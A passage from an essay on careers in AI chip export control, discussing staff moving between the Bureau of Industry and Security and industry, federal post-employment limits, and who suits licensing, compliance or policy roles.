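Of these remedies, I would start with permanent jobs for proven fellows and a small shared team of well-paid engineers. AI tools are worth buying at the same time because they help current staff. None of these measures will keep experts for long if managers ignore their advice.

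### Between government and industry

Many people who leave BIS stay in the field. Borman joined the law firm Akin, and Dan Clutch, a former acting head of export enforcement, went to the machinery maker Caterpillar, according to Business Standard's *Trump admin pushes out official whose unit banned Chinese vehicles*. Albanese is also at Akin, which advertises on its website her role in developing the AI chip rules. *Commerce Department Senior Counsel Joins MoFo In DC* (Rodgers, 2026) reported that a senior Commerce lawyer who supported BIS moved to Morrison Foerster in May 2026. That October, two former federal prosecutors with years of export control experience announced their own firm, according to Law360's *Ex-DOJ, Commerce Dept. Leaders Open Export Controls Shop*.

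This movement also has some benefits for compute governance. A former enforcement chief can tell a company which warning signs it has missed, and clients may listen more readily to someone who used to bring the cases. Nvidia therefore has good reasons to want government experience on its new intelligence team. People also move into government from the private sector. Kessler came to BIS from private practice, where he had worked on national security issues involving China.

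Officials may start to think about their next employer before they leave. A licensing officer who hopes to work for a chip company may avoid annoying it. After leaving, the officer still knows which shipments BIS examines closely and whom to call. Several people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that when chip companies complain about delays, Kessler tells them to phone him to get a license approved. If companies get licenses this way, personal contacts matter more than a good application.

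Federal law puts some limits on this:

- Former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific case, such as a license application or investigation, in which they took a substantial personal part.
- For two years, they may not do so on specific cases that were under their authority during their last year.
- Senior officials may not lobby their old agency on anyone else's behalf for a year.
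- Officials who are discussing a job with a company must stay out of matters that affect its finances.

These limits have large gaps. A general regulation isn't normally a "specific case", so someone who wrote the chip thresholds can go straight to a company that wants to design around them. The law also generally permits former officials to give advice behind the scenes, as long as somebody else speaks to the agency. Banning such advice would go too far, because exporters need it to obey the rules and officials need to earn a living. It would be better to extend the waiting period for people who set thresholds and pay them enough to make it fair.

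People who move from industry to government face restrictions too. An engineer who joins BIS from Nvidia would normally have to stay out of Nvidia's cases for a year. Much of BIS's work on AI chips involves Nvidia, so the engineer might spend that year on less important cases. The engineer also couldn't work on matters affecting Nvidia while owning more than a small amount of its stock. BIS should raise both problems before making an offer.

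### Who should choose a different job

Someone unwilling to sell a large holding of chip stock shouldn't become a licensing officer. A technical job at a think tank might suit them better, provided they disclose the holding.

Engineers who want to build things may be unhappy in policy. 80,000 Hours warns that some "technical" jobs consist mainly of writing and talking. Advising a Senate committee is one such job. These engineers would probably prefer to build or attack verification devices.

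Joining BIS now is risky for people who need a predictable career. The agency may double in size, but within about a year and a half it has also had a tenth of its budget withheld and lost a fifth of its staff. A cloud provider's compliance team offers more job security, at least while large customers have to prove who owns them.

Compliance officers who can't refuse a profitable order when a senior executive is angry about it will be ineffective, however well they know the law. An investigator used to hostile witnesses may therefore do better than a brilliant lawyer who hates conflict.

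A committed campaigner for or against chip controls can do useful work at an advocacy group but shouldn't run the official count of smuggled chips or inspect sites under a treaty. The other side would have an easy reason to reject the findings, even if they were correct.

For someone who plans to spend two years at a chip company and then move into public service, 80,000 Hours suggests saving more than usual during those years, because people get used to industry pay and find it hard to leave. It also points out that work on faster or cheaper chips could speed up the development of AI. For someone who entered the field to reduce that danger, a security or compliance job at the same company would be a better place to learn.
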